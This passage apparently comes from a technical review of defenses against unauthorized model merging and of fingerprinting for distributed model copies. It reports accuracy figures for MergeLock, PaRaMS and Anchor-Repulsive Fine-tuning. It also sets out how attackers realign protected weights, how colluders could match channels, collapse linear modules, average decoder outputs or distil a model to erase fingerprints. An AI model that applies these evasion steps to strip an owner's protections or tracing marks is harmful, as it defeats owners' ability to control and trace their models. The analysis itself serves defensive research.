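The researchers tested the attack on image classifiers fine-tuned for eight tasks. They protected one model at a time, merged all eight and measured accuracy on the protected model's task. Average accuracy was 67.2% with no protection, 5.1% with MergeLock and 66.4% after realignment. On Qwen2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, the average score on three benchmarks fell from 49.1 to 2.3 with MergeLock and returned to 49.0 after realignment. Using PaRaMS and MergeLock together gave no extra protection.

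The attacker doesn't need to know which defence the owner chose, or whether there is one. Realigning an unprotected model left its average accuracy unchanged at 88.8%, so an attacker can realign every model.

Guo and colleagues also proved that the error in the recovered attention weights is no larger than the change made by fine-tuning. This guarantee is weak, because an attacker could meet the same bound by using the base model's attention weights instead. The accuracy of the merged models is better evidence that the skill survives.

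Wang and colleagues had tried to realign MergeLock models too, but recovered almost nothing. They allowed only rotations of the weights, which cannot undo the stretching that MergeLock's matrices also apply. They had also aligned the protected model to another fine-tuned model instead of the base, but that probably mattered less because both fine-tuned models are very close to the base.

A distributor can also use realignment. If a leaker has reordered a model's units to hide a mark in the weights, the distributor should be able to restore the order by comparing the model with the original before reading the mark.

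### Moving the model away from its base

Guo and colleagues proposed Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning (ARF) as a defense against their own attack. The attack works because the model stays close to its base, so ARF adds a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the attention weights away from their base values until they have moved by 5% of their original size. The owner then applies secret matrices as before. Because the weights have changed much more, the realignment calculation no longer recovers the right transformation.

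With ARF, the attack raised the merged model's accuracy to only 27.4%, compared with 66.4% for MergeLock. Protection lowered the model's own accuracy from 88.8% to 88.1%. On a larger image model, the attack reached 29.3%, compared with 84.6% for an unprotected merged model.

These results come from the attack that the researchers designed before ARF. An attacker who knows about ARF might find a better way to estimate the transformation. ARF also has to be part of the fine-tuning, so adding it to a finished model takes more work than reordering the units.

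### Colluders who have only their own copies

Some distributors never publish a base model. When one is published, the distributed copies may still contain parts that it lacks. Stable Diffusion 2 is public, for example, but Fei and colleagues transform a module that they added themselves. Without a public version of a part, colluders can only realign their copies of it to one another.

In an appendix, Fei and colleagues estimate how hard it would be for colluders to align two copies. They assume that the colluders know the network's design and how the transformation works, but not the secret keys. The colluders would have to find the right order of 128 channels among 128! possibilities and the right signs among 2²⁵⁶, which makes more than 10²⁹² combinations before counting the scaling factors. They would also have to run the model to check each guess.

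That number rules out blind guessing, but colluders can look at the weights. A shuffled pack of cards has about 10⁶⁸ possible orders, yet anyone who can see the faces can sort it. The protection therefore depends mainly on whether colluders can still recognize matching channels after the transformation.

In the scheme as Fei and colleagues describe it, colluders should be able to match the channels in one copy with those in another. Before the transformation, the module's two linear layers are the same in every copy, and only the factors and offsets between them depend on the fingerprint. The transformation may move a channel, but it multiplies all of the channel's incoming weights by the same number, which preserves their proportions. If three of those weights are in the ratio 1 to −2 to 5 in one copy, they are in the same ratio in every other copy. Comparing every channel in one copy with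 every channel in another takes 128 × 128, or 16,384, comparisons. A matching pair also reveals the relative scale and sign.

A more basic weakness is that the module contains only linear steps, so its two layers and the factors between them are equivalent to a single linear layer with an offset. That layer is the same whichever key the distributor used. Averaging the copies with their layers combined in this way would give the same result as averaging untransformed copies, which produced good images and a blurred fingerprint.

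Both arguments follow from the published design, but Fei and colleagues tested neither. Their experiments with other mixing rules combined the weights without aligning them first. The FID of 79.5 is therefore good evidence that the defense works against colluders who average their files directly, but it provides little evidence about colluders who study the files beforehand.

A nonlinear step between the layers, like the one in the two-unit example, would prevent colluders from collapsing the module into one layer. It would also rule out sign flips, but colluders could still match the channels by the proportions of their incoming weights. To prevent matching, the distributor has to make the weights themselves different.

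Using ARF once, before making the copies, would not achieve this, because all the copies would move away from the base in the same direction and still match one another. The distributor could push each copy in its own direction, but that would take a separate round of fine-tuning for every recipient, which Fei and colleagues designed their scheme to avoid. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested how far apart individualized copies must be before a coalition can no longer align them.

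### Keeping the copies separate

A coalition can also avoid the defence by never mixing weights. Each copy still works on its own, so the members can run their copies side by side and combine the answers, as they can with language models.

This attack would take little computation against the scheme of Fei and colleagues. Only the decoder differs between recipients, so the coalition could run the rest of the generator once, pass the result through each member's decoder and average the finished pictures. The average should look normal, because the pictures would be almost identical apart from their fingerprints. The transformation does not prevent this attack, because it leaves every decoder's output unchanged. Only a code that can identify colluders from the averaged pictures would help.

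Colluders who want a single model can use distillation. Wei and colleagues tested this against PaRaMS with the extra random deletions. The merged model reached 82.3%, close to the 84.1% it reached without any defence. They expected distillation to defeat every defence that leaves the original model working, but considered it impractical because it costs more than fine-tuning a new model and needs suitable data. In their test, the new model started from the public base. Colluders without a base would have to start from another model or train one from scratch.
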